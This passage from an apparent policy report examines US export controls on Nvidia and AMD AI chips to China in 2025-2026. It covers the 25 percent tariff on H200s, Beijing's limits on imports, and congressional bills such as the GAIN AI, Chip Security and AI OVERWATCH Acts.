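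Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the administration what legal authority it had for making revenue-sharing a condition of export licences. The companies that would pay were best placed to challenge the condition in court, but they also needed the government's permission for future sales. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026 described no lawsuits over licence payments, only lawsuits over what it had told investors about cryptocurrency miners' demand for its chips in 2017 and 2018.

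### How the 25 percent share became an import tariff

When Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December 2025, he again promised the government a share of the revenue, this time 25 percent. Five weeks later he turned the share into a tariff by signing the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

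An export licence and a tariff do not normally meet, because Nvidia could ship a chip straight from Taiwan to China. For the H200, the government connected them in four steps:

1. A manufacturer in Taiwan makes the chip, and Nvidia brings it into the United States because its licences require an inspection there.
2. The importer pays duty of 25 percent of the chip's declared value.
3. An independent laboratory checks that the chip's performance is within the January 2026 limits.
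4. Nvidia exports the chip to the approved Chinese buyer.

Customs normally refunds 99 percent of the duty on goods that later leave the country. The proclamation rules out this refund, known as drawback. Without this rule, the tariff would have raised almost nothing from chips sent to China.

The tariff covers chips within two narrow ranges of processing speed and memory bandwidth, which fit the H200 and AMD's MI325X. A White House fact sheet named both chips, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The H100's memory bandwidth is too low for either range, so Nvidia would owe nothing under this tariff on H100s for China. The government would have to add another range to collect the tariff on a Blackwell chip.

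Chips for most American uses are exempt from the tariff, including those for large data centres, research, startups and public agencies. In *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the law firm White & Case describes the tariff as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States".

This fits poorly with the official justification. Lutnick's investigation found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips and fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. Yet the tariff exempts most of the covered chips that Americans use and taxes those that are soon exported. The proclamation's stated reasons do not mention China. According to the proclamation, the tariff will encourage domestic manufacturing. A chip made entirely in the United States would indeed owe no duty.

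### Whether the tariff avoids the legal objections

The tariff avoids the objection to licence fees because the government charges it on imports, under a different law (Section 232) and by a published rule. The Supreme Court has also read Section 232 broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), it let the president use the section to charge fees on imported oil.

The Export Clause is a more serious problem. BIS requires the chips to pass through the United States as a condition of export, and the duty falls mainly on those that leave again. A court might call this an export tax if it considered how the duty works rather than what it is called, as the Court did in the harbour case.

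The government has two good replies. The first is that the importer owes the duty when the chip arrives, before its export from the United States begins. The second is that the duty also applies to some chips that stay in the country. The proclamation's exemption for American data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an established company buying H200s for a smaller one might owe the duty unless another exemption applied. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for export. But that tax applied equally to cheese sold at home, whereas most American buyers of H200s are exempt from the duty.

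### The duty on a $300 million shipment

Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company for $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. The duty depends on the value declared when the chips enter the United States. That value could be lower than the sale price if, for example, Nvidia imports the chips at the price it pays a manufacturer.

| Case | Declared value ($ million) | Duty ($ million) | Buyer pays ($ million) | Nvidia keeps after duty ($ million) |
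|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia bears the duty | 300 | 75 | 300 | 225 |
| Nvidia bears the duty on a lower declared value | 200 | 50 | 300 | 250 |
| The buyer bears the duty | 400 | 100 | 400 | 300 |

If the declared value equals the sale price, Nvidia would have to raise the price by a third, to $40,000 per chip, to pass on the whole duty, because the duty rises with the price.

In practice, Nvidia has paid the tariff itself. It told investors in its July-quarter filing that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" and did not expect to do so on later sales. It can afford this because the division that sells AI chips made an operating profit of 71 cents on each dollar of revenue that quarter. If the H200 is about as profitable, a 25 percent duty would still leave a profit of 46 cents on the dollar.

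The Treasury gains less than the full duty because Nvidia can deduct the duty from its taxable profit. At the company's recent tax rate of 16.5 percent, a $75 million duty would reduce its income tax by about $12 million, leaving the government with a net gain of about $63 million.

### How much the government could have received

Nvidia's sales put a rough ceiling on the government's receipts from its chips, if the whole sale price counts as the declared value.

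| Sales | Nvidia's licensed revenue | Rate | Most the government could have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, August to November 2025 | About $50 million | 15% | $7.5 million |
| H200, quarter to 26 July 2026 | Under $890 million | 25% | $223 million |
| Hopper chips, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |

The July figure comes from Nvidia's statement that H200 shipments under the licences made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, so actual sales could have been much smaller. The October calculation assumes that all the Hopper chips were H200s and that the tariff was paid on them.

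These ceilings total about $830 million, less than 25% of what HotHardware had expected from the H20 alone. Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* projected more than $1 billion a quarter if sales recovered. Licensed shipments stopped in November 2026, so further receipts depend on whether shipments resume.

### What the payment does to the dependence strategy

The dependence strategy works only if American chips are attractive to Chinese buyers, and a levy can make them more expensive. In the example above, passing on the duty would raise the price of an H200 from $30,000 to $40,000. Huawei's quoted price for its 950DT is about $37,000, so the H200 would become more expensive than its Chinese rival instead of cheaper. Many buyers might still pay extra for CUDA, but the strategy's supporters want staying on it to be an easy choice.

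Nvidia has absorbed the duty, so the harm to the strategy has probably been small so far. But the duty reduces Nvidia's profits, and part of the money from Chinese sales that ITIF wanted to fund American research goes to the Treasury instead. Nvidia also loses the duty it paid if it imports chips for China and then cannot deliver them, which discourages it from preparing large shipments before the Chinese government approves them.

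### What the payment does to the denial strategy

Supporters of denial object that the payment gives the government a reason to approve sales. Moolenaar warned of this incentive in August 2025.

The administration's decisions are some evidence against the idea that it approved sales for the money. In November 2025, three months after the 15 percent arrangement, it refused to allow sales of the Blackwell-based B30A, even though a share of Blackwell sales could have brought in far more than a share of H20 sales. It also capped H200 exports, which limited how much it could collect.

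Krishnamoorthi's main complaint was that by "putting a price on our security concerns", the United States tells China and American allies that its principles are negotiable. The controls depend on those allies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted their own companies' sales of chipmaking machines to China, partly at American request. It is harder for Washington to ask them to give up that revenue for security while it takes a share of American companies' chip sales to China.

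The charge is strongest against the H20 payment. Officials had restricted the chip on security grounds, and Nvidia's paying 15 percent does nothing to reduce the risk that a Chinese military laboratory could use an H20.

### The defence of a levy

If the government allows the sales anyway, charging for them has advantages over a free licence. The public bears any security risk while Nvidia makes the profit, so it is reasonable for the public to get some of the money. A tax can also discourage the least valuable sales without banning all of them.

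A levy can also steer scarce chips towards American customers. If an American and a Chinese company both offer $30,000 for an H200 and the American purchase is exempt, Nvidia keeps $30,000 from the American sale and $22,500 from the Chinese one. The Chinese company would have to offer $40,000 for Nvidia to keep the same amount. The levy also gives Nvidia an incentive to use its memory and manufacturing capacity for newer chips that it can sell at home instead of H200s for China.

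However, both levies are poorly designed to offset a security risk. They depend on a chip's price, not on what its buyer could do with it, and the duty does not rise as China's total computing power grows. The government also has not tied the money to enforcement. At the ceiling of $600 million, one quarter's duty would be about three times the $191 million BIS received for all of 2024. Spending some of the revenue on inspectors would give supporters of denial something in return for the extra chips.

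## What China bought once sales were allowed

The government's share of chip revenue was small because China bought few of the chips on offer. The low sales matter more to the dependence strategy than to the Treasury, because the strategy works only if Chinese developers get the chips and come to rely on them.

Before a Chinese company can use an American AI chip, Nvidia or AMD has to apply for a licence, BIS has to approve it, the Chinese government has to permit the import, and the seller has to deliver. In 2026 BIS approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips, and Chinese companies wanted them, but their government kept most of the chips out.

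### How China turned down the H20

The H20 came back on sale in July 2025. That month, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors, citing the country's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. In August, according to Wang and Delach, People's Daily ran a commentary asking how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its chips were secure. Officials also advised large technology companies to stop ordering the H20.

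Chinese regulators didn't need to publish a ban, because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent depend on their goodwill and rarely ignore their advice. By November Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20s, a tiny fraction of its sales before the American restriction.

Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology struck senior Chinese leaders as "insulting" and intensified China's existing effort to move away from foreign chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. In China, the word "addicted" recalls the Opium Wars, after which the country had to accept the opium trade and give up Hong Kong.

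Lutnick's remark probably affected the timing of the refusal more than the outcome. Chinese officials had wanted to reduce their reliance on foreign chips for years, and they later restricted the H200, which Trump approved almost five months after the remark. But Lutnick had told them plainly what the sales were meant to achieve, which gave them a reason to refuse even a good chip.

### The debate in China over the H200

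The much faster H200 was more tempting. Chinese commentators who favoured buying it argued that China was short of computing power, not ideas or engineers, and that refusing the chip would leave the country further behind the United States. State media partly agreed. Wang and Delach cite an admission in a July 2025 People's Daily interview that the Nvidia chip then open to Chinese buyers could not meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models. Securities Times reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still preferred for heavy training.

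Opponents of the imports worried about another cut-off and about being locked in to CUDA. They also argued that imports would deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers, experience and feedback when they needed them most. ITIF uses the same argument to support selling the chips to China.

Some companies had reasons to support both sides. Alibaba hoped to get H200s, but in early 2026 it also pressed ahead with the Zhenwu 810E, its own chip for training and inference. Such a company may want Nvidia's chips badly this year and still plan to do without them later.

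Wang and Delach conclude that the most authoritative commentary mostly treated renewed dependence as the greater danger. Commentary in state newspapers is imperfect evidence of how officials made a decision, because editors tend to defend a policy once the leadership has chosen it. But the government's later decisions fit the commentary well.

Sacks had defended chip sales as a way to take market share from Huawei. But by 13 January 2026, when BIS announced its easier licensing policy, he had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a Bloomberg headline cited by Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

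### Orders and American licences

Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or over $50 billion in total, when Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures cited by the news site Forkast. Many of these orders were probably closer to requests than to firm purchases because, according to Wang and Delach, companies had not yet turned their Chinese approvals into purchase orders.

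The US government caused some of the early delay. In February the State Department pushed for tighter conditions and a national security review before BIS granted licences. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

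The best evidence on licences comes from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who published records in November 2026 that the government normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. EconoTimes lists the main buyers:

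| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Others | About 308,000 |

BIS probably used 75,000 chips as a limit, because the number comes up so often. ByteDance and Tencent each got 150,000 by combining 75,000 Nvidia chips with 75,000 AMD chips licensed to a subsidiary. If BIS meant to limit each customer, the limit was easy to get around.

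At least 225,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, which leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The committee says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smuggling.

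The records only show what had happened by 11 May, so some of the approved chips may have reached China later. The requests are an even weaker guide to sales than the approvals, because an exporter loses little by asking for more than it can supply.

BIS kept approving buyers that summer. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that in July it cleared a unit of ZTE, which an American ban had nearly put out of business in 2018, and two other Chinese companies. American licences were no longer holding back sales by then, but few chips were being shipped. On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments" under the licences for H200s and similar chips, and he called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

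### Chinese permission and the first deliveries

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately. Early in 2026 the government reportedly authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but with restrictive conditions. It also considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order, so each order from Nvidia would have added to demand for Huawei's chips.

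Chinese officials loosened their position in July. They told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted the companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that each company also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts told Feng that the government probably wanted to ease the shortage of training chips temporarily while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

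This policy reflects that it is harder to switch away from Nvidia for training than for inference. Chinese developers could stay dependent on Nvidia for training for a few years, but officials could withdraw permission as the alternatives improved.

The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Several other large internet companies had received similar numbers by early November, and small quantities also arrived through intermediaries.

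Beijing wanted most of the American chips each company was allowed to buy to stay off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But Hong Kong lacks the power to run so many chips. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, about two and a half times as much as the computers at Huawei's Horinger data centre, and the rest of their servers and the cooling would add to that.

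Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would pay for 80,000 to 90,000 chips at $27,000 to $30,000 each. The number is uncertain because Nvidia reported sales of licensed "Hopper" products, which could include some H20s. The estimates for each step cover different chips and dates, but together they show where most of the sales stopped:

| Step | Number of chips | What it covers |
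|---|---|---|
| Orders | More than 2 million | H200s, early 2026 |
| Licence applications | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| American licences | 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chinese permission | Perhaps fewer than 200,000 | H200s for training, July 2026 |
| Licensed sales | 80,000 to 90,000 | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies | H200s, by early November 2026 |

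Nvidia therefore sold about one chip in that quarter for every ten that BIS had approved by May. AMD's deliveries would raise the total, but probably not by enough to change that ratio much.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with these sales. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales that quarter. Nvidia may still have owned most of them, since Tom's Hardware reported in August that it was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. But if the chips had passed through the United States, as Nvidia's licences require, the company could have owed about $4 billion in duty on chips it had not sold. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high, or may include chips that arrived by other routes.

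### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Kress did not explain the halt in November or say whether shipments would resume. Beijing's limits are one likely cause. If the Chinese government had approved only a small batch and Nvidia had already delivered it, Nvidia had little left to ship.

Nvidia also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to Beijing. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links the announcement to closer scrutiny of the company's China sales after the revelations about Huang. BIS had filed its rule on remote access the day before the announcement. Technopolis News reports that on the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, as saying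 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

Nvidia probably ended the sales for both reasons. Political pressure at home made them risky, and China's restrictions meant that Nvidia gave up little by stopping. Nvidia would have had a much stronger reason to defend the trade if Beijing had been ready to admit hundreds of thousands of H200s. The halt is therefore poor evidence that China rejected the chips. The small number that China admitted between January and October, when Nvidia was eager to sell, is better evidence.

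### What the refusals show

Chinese companies were willing to buy. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is over $110,000 per chip, compared with the $27,000 at which companies had ordered them legally. The server's other expensive parts explain only some of the difference. Supporters of the dependence strategy correctly predicted this demand but misjudged the Chinese government's willingness to overrule the companies.

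One explanation is that the United States offered chips that were too weak. This fits the H20 fairly well, since Chinese officials could turn it down with little harm to training. The much stronger H200 also sold far better, at up to $2.4 billion in its best quarter. But the Chinese government still let in only a small fraction of the H200s that its companies wanted. Selling Blackwell chips freely would test the explanation better, but few people in Washington want to do that.

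The offer may instead have come too late. Before the 2022 controls, Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips freely, and by Huang's account Nvidia had 95 percent of the market. The government began rejecting the chips only after nearly three years of restrictions had shown the danger of relying on them. The exception for training is consistent with this explanation, because Chinese developers had made less progress in moving that work to other chips. However, China's campaign for self-sufficiency is older than the controls, and Huawei's chips were much worse before 2022. Beijing might have started to restrict Nvidia once Huawei improved, even without the U.S. controls.

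Beijing may protect its chipmakers whatever the United States offers, which would be worse for the strategy's supporters. The strongest evidence is that it refused H200s during a shortage. If the report about Hong Kong is right, the government held back about seven times the computing power of Horinger while Huawei was unable to fill its orders. Few governments would give up that much computing power just to complain about American reliability.

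Beijing could also have been bargaining for a better chip. The Atlantic Council suggested this about the H20, but China did not rush to buy the H200 when Trump offered it. Xi could have been holding out for Blackwell chips or for an end to other controls. If so, Chinese negotiators would probably have tied import approvals to an American concession, but no such demand is publicly known.

Future events could separate these explanations:

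| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were too weak | Beijing freely admits a Blackwell chip | The H200 sold far better than the H20, but Beijing still limited it |
| The offer came too late | Beijing keeps admitting chips for work that still depends on CUDA | Officials allowed H200s for training and discouraged them for inference |
| Beijing puts self-sufficiency first | Imports shrink as Chinese production grows, even if American supply is reliable | Officials withheld H200s during a shortage |
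| Beijing was bargaining | Large import approvals follow an American concession | No publicly known case |

The evidence so far best fits the view that the Chinese government puts self-sufficiency first and makes temporary exceptions where Chinese chips fall short. The evidence does not rule out that American controls hardened this policy. Testing whether they did would require several years of uninterrupted American sales, but American policy has not stayed the same for a full year.

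By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are cheaper and less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export limits. Their combined list price exceeds $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in its best quarter. If Beijing admits the cards, large numbers of Chinese developers will keep working in CUDA, and Beijing's objection to American chips will look narrower than the H200 episode suggests. But Beijing may not admit them. Orders for two million H200s led to few deliveries, and the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told companies to stop buying an earlier card in the same line, the RTX Pro 6000D.

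## Congressional opposition to the sales

Members of both parties in Congress tried to limit the sales by law while the Chinese government was limiting purchases of American chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves licensing to the Commerce Department. Members who object to a licence can demand answers and hold hearings, but they can stop it only by changing the law, and the president can veto a stand-alone bill. They therefore tried to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Their first attempt failed in December 2025. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to include three export-control bills.

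### Moolenaar's letter of July 2025

On 18 July 2025, four days after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick on the committee's behalf. Officials had defended the decision by comparing the H20 with better American chips, and Lutnick had called it the "fourth one down". Moolenaar called this "the wrong comparison". He argued that the controls exist to keep China's military from developing advanced AI, so officials should compare the H20 with the chips that Chinese companies can buy at home in large numbers. A chip that is obsolete in the United States may still be better than anything on sale in China.

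Moolenaar overstated the H20's advantage when he wrote that it "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could make. The H20 read its memory about 25 percent faster than Huawei's 910C, but the 910C calculated about five times as fast as the H20. His argument was therefore much stronger for inference than for training. Nvidia could, however, deliver far more chips than Huawei.

Chinese companies reportedly trained models on H20s, and Moolenaar gave Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as an example. American rules restrict exports for supercomputers, and about 4,550 H20s are enough to make one. Moolenaar thought Tencent had almost certainly used a larger cluster than that, and he saw growing evidence that Chinese companies were breaking the rule.

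He asked the Commerce Department for a briefing by 8 August on eight subjects, including the licensing policy for the H20, the number of chips and their buyers, what had changed since the April ban, and how officials would keep the chips from the Chinese military. He also asked how much the military would gain if a licensed buyer passed the chips on. The question about what had changed was awkward, because Lutnick had already said on television that the H20 was part of the deal for rare-earth magnets.

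Commerce could ignore a letter, but several of the bills that followed would have legally required it to answer such questions. Moolenaar proposed a limit tied to the best Chinese chips, which became the rolling technical threshold.

### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, led the GAIN AI Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, joined them. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covers exports of data-centre chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and to companies with headquarters there. An exporter would have to certify that:

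- it had advertised the chips publicly and given American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them
- no American customer was waiting for the same chip, or for a comparable one from similar production lines
- it foresaw no such backlog, and no loss of production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms

BIS would have to refuse any application without the certificate.

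The condition on backlogs is much stricter than the bill's "America first" framing suggests. If Nvidia wanted to sell Alibaba 10,000 H200s that no American company wanted, it still could not sign the certificate while an American company was waiting for Blackwell chips that need the same packaging lines at TSMC. Those lines were badly short of capacity by the time BIS wrote its January 2026 rule, so the bill would probably have stopped most sales to China for as long as the AI boom lasted.

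Under the bill, a "trusted" American company could also send chips to its own data centres in most other countries without the usual licences, as long as it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States. This may help explain why the cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill.

### How the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate and then disappeared

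The House passed its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA by 231 votes to 196 on 10 September 2025, without the GAIN AI Act or the Chip Security Act, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). In the Senate, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, put the GAIN AI Act into his package of amendments. The Senate passed its version, which included the act, by 77 votes to 20 in October. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

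The White House had opposed the measure before the Senate voted. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks urged Senate Republicans in September to drop it. The administration worried that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reports that in November White House officials were still asking members of Congress to reject it.

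Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association also lobbied on that side. On 3 December Huang spoke to reporters at the Capitol, outside the office of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Bloomberg reported that day that the measure was not in the final bill, in an article that TTNews carried under the title *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

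The headline credits Nvidia, but the White House probably mattered at least as much. Nvidia and the White House had both opposed the measure in September, but the Senate kept it. The final negotiations involved fewer people, and the House had never passed the measure, so Republican leaders could drop it without asking anyone to vote against it. They had little reason to impose a limit Trump did not want. Trump approved sales of the H200 to China five days after Bloomberg's report.

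### The case against putting American buyers first

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the bill has little to do with security. It calls the bill protectionist because it would favour American customers by rationing chips that Chinese customers could otherwise lawfully buy. The commentary also argues that American customers face no shortage, and quotes Nvidia's assurance that it never deprives them to serve the rest of the world. Nvidia added that the bill would restrict global competition.

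Such a rule has a serious drawback for the dependence strategy, because foreign customers have good reason to dislike it. A buyer planning a data centre needs to know when its chips will arrive. If any American company could claim the order within three weeks, or an American backlog could block it, a supplier such as Huawei would look safer even with a slower chip.

The objections partly contradict each other. If no American customer was waiting for chips, Nvidia could have signed the certificate and lost little beyond the 15 days. The certificate would have stopped large sales only if American customers were short of chips or close to it. The bill also did not restrict sales to ordinary buyers in Europe and most of Asia, so it would have had little effect on competition outside China.

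The charge of protectionism is harder to answer, because the bill would block a sale only when an American buyer wants the chip, regardless of the danger the sale poses. If the AI boom ended and American demand fell, the bill would let China buy as many chips as BIS would license.

### The SAFE Chips Act: a fixed period of denial

On 4 December 2025, the day after the GAIN AI Act's defeat became public, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a simpler bill with four other senators. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require the commerce secretary to refuse every licence to export advanced data-centre chips to China and other adversaries. It would also prevent the secretary from changing the definition of an advanced chip for 30 months.

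The bill's limits are just above the H20's specifications. They allow memory bandwidth of up to 4,100 gigabytes a second, and the H20 has 4,000. They allow memory bandwidth and link speed to total just under 5,000, and the H20 reaches 4,900. The sponsors seem to have intended to leave the H20 on sale while blocking the H200, whose processing speed is more than three times the main limit. In effect, the bill would have frozen American policy as it stood after July 2025.

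After 30 months, the secretary could loosen the definition only with a majority vote of an interagency committee. Officials would also have to brief Congress 30 days ahead on how the new sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies and China's military, and on how the United States would keep its advantage in computing power.

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in a press release from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) that adversaries should not get high-performance chips "only to use them against us". The bill had five Republican and five Democratic sponsors by early 2026, but BillTrack50 recorded no action on it after it was referred to the Senate Banking Committee. Negotiators did not include it in the fiscal 2027 defence bill, though another bill still proposed denying chips for a fixed period.

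### The Chip Security Act: checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling rather than licensed sales. Representatives Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) and Bill Foster (D-Illinois) introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) sponsored the Senate version (FDD Action, 2026). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cosponsored the House bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. One way to check is for a server at a known location to send the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If a chip was supposed to be in Singapore but was really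 in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds.

The requirement has since become looser. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version he offered for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, gives the department a year and lets it accept other checks, such as periodic inspections of the data centre or a reliable American company's attestation that all the chips are still there. The department may waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, any physical change to the hardware, or a device that stops a chip outside a permitted area.

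These concessions answer two objections. Chipmakers would not have to redesign their products, and Washington would not be asking for the remote off switch that Chinese regulators said they feared. The concessions would also weaken enforcement, because an inspector could miss chips shipped out between visits, while a timed signal can check a chip every hour.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill gained urgency from a case brought a week earlier, in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

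The administration had less reason to resist the Chip Security Act. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances Chip Security Act*, Huizenga noted that administration officials had helped draft the bill and that Trump's AI Action Plan recommended such measures. Supporters of either strategy can vote for the bill, because smuggling undermines both.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act: congressional review of licences

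Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump approved H200 sales to China. He modelled the bill on Congress's review of arms sales, which dates from 1976. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), he argued that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". Banks introduced the Senate version in April 2026 with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors.

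The fullest public version of the text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Mast (2026) offered for the defence bill in June. It sorts data-centre chips into two groups and would require BIS to refuse every licence for the "restricted" group, chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The January 2026 rule uses the same threshold to separate case-by-case review from a presumption of denial. A B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is well above it.

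Mast's text also restricts any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Without this clause, Nvidia could design another cut-down Blackwell for China. The B30A would have had a TPP of about 18,000, below the main limit, but the lower limit would apply to it as a new product.

For less powerful chips, including the H200, BIS would have to send each licence application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it sent the application between 10 July and 7 September, when members are usually away. Officials would have to name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the sale would not help China's military, reduce supply to American customers or harm the American advantage in total computing power. Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution.

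| Chip | GAIN AI Act | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Only if no American buyer is waiting | Not covered | 30-day review |
| H200 | Only if no American buyer is waiting | Refused for at least 30 months | 30-day review |
| B30A and B200 | Only if no American buyer is waiting | Refused for at least 30 months | Refused |

The review gives Congress less power than it seems to, because the president can veto a joint resolution blocking a sale. Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. If Congress passed a resolution against H200 sales, a president who wanted them could veto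 it, and Congress would again fail to override him.

The certificates could matter more. Selling China a million H200s could cut the American advantage in new computing power by more than half, so an official would struggle to certify that the sale would not harm that advantage. An official willing to certify it could still argue that the United States would remain far ahead, but would have to give Congress the analysis behind that claim.

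Mast's June text goes further. It would end all existing licences for covered chips and make BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after the commerce secretary gives Congress a national AI strategy. The secretary would have to determine, among other things, whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. The dependence strategy rests largely on this question, and the administration approved the H200 without publishing an answer. The text sets no deadline for the national AI strategy, so a secretary who opposed the sales could prolong the freeze by not finishing it.

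### Arguments over the AI OVERWATCH Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted against it and did not explain why at the meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present".

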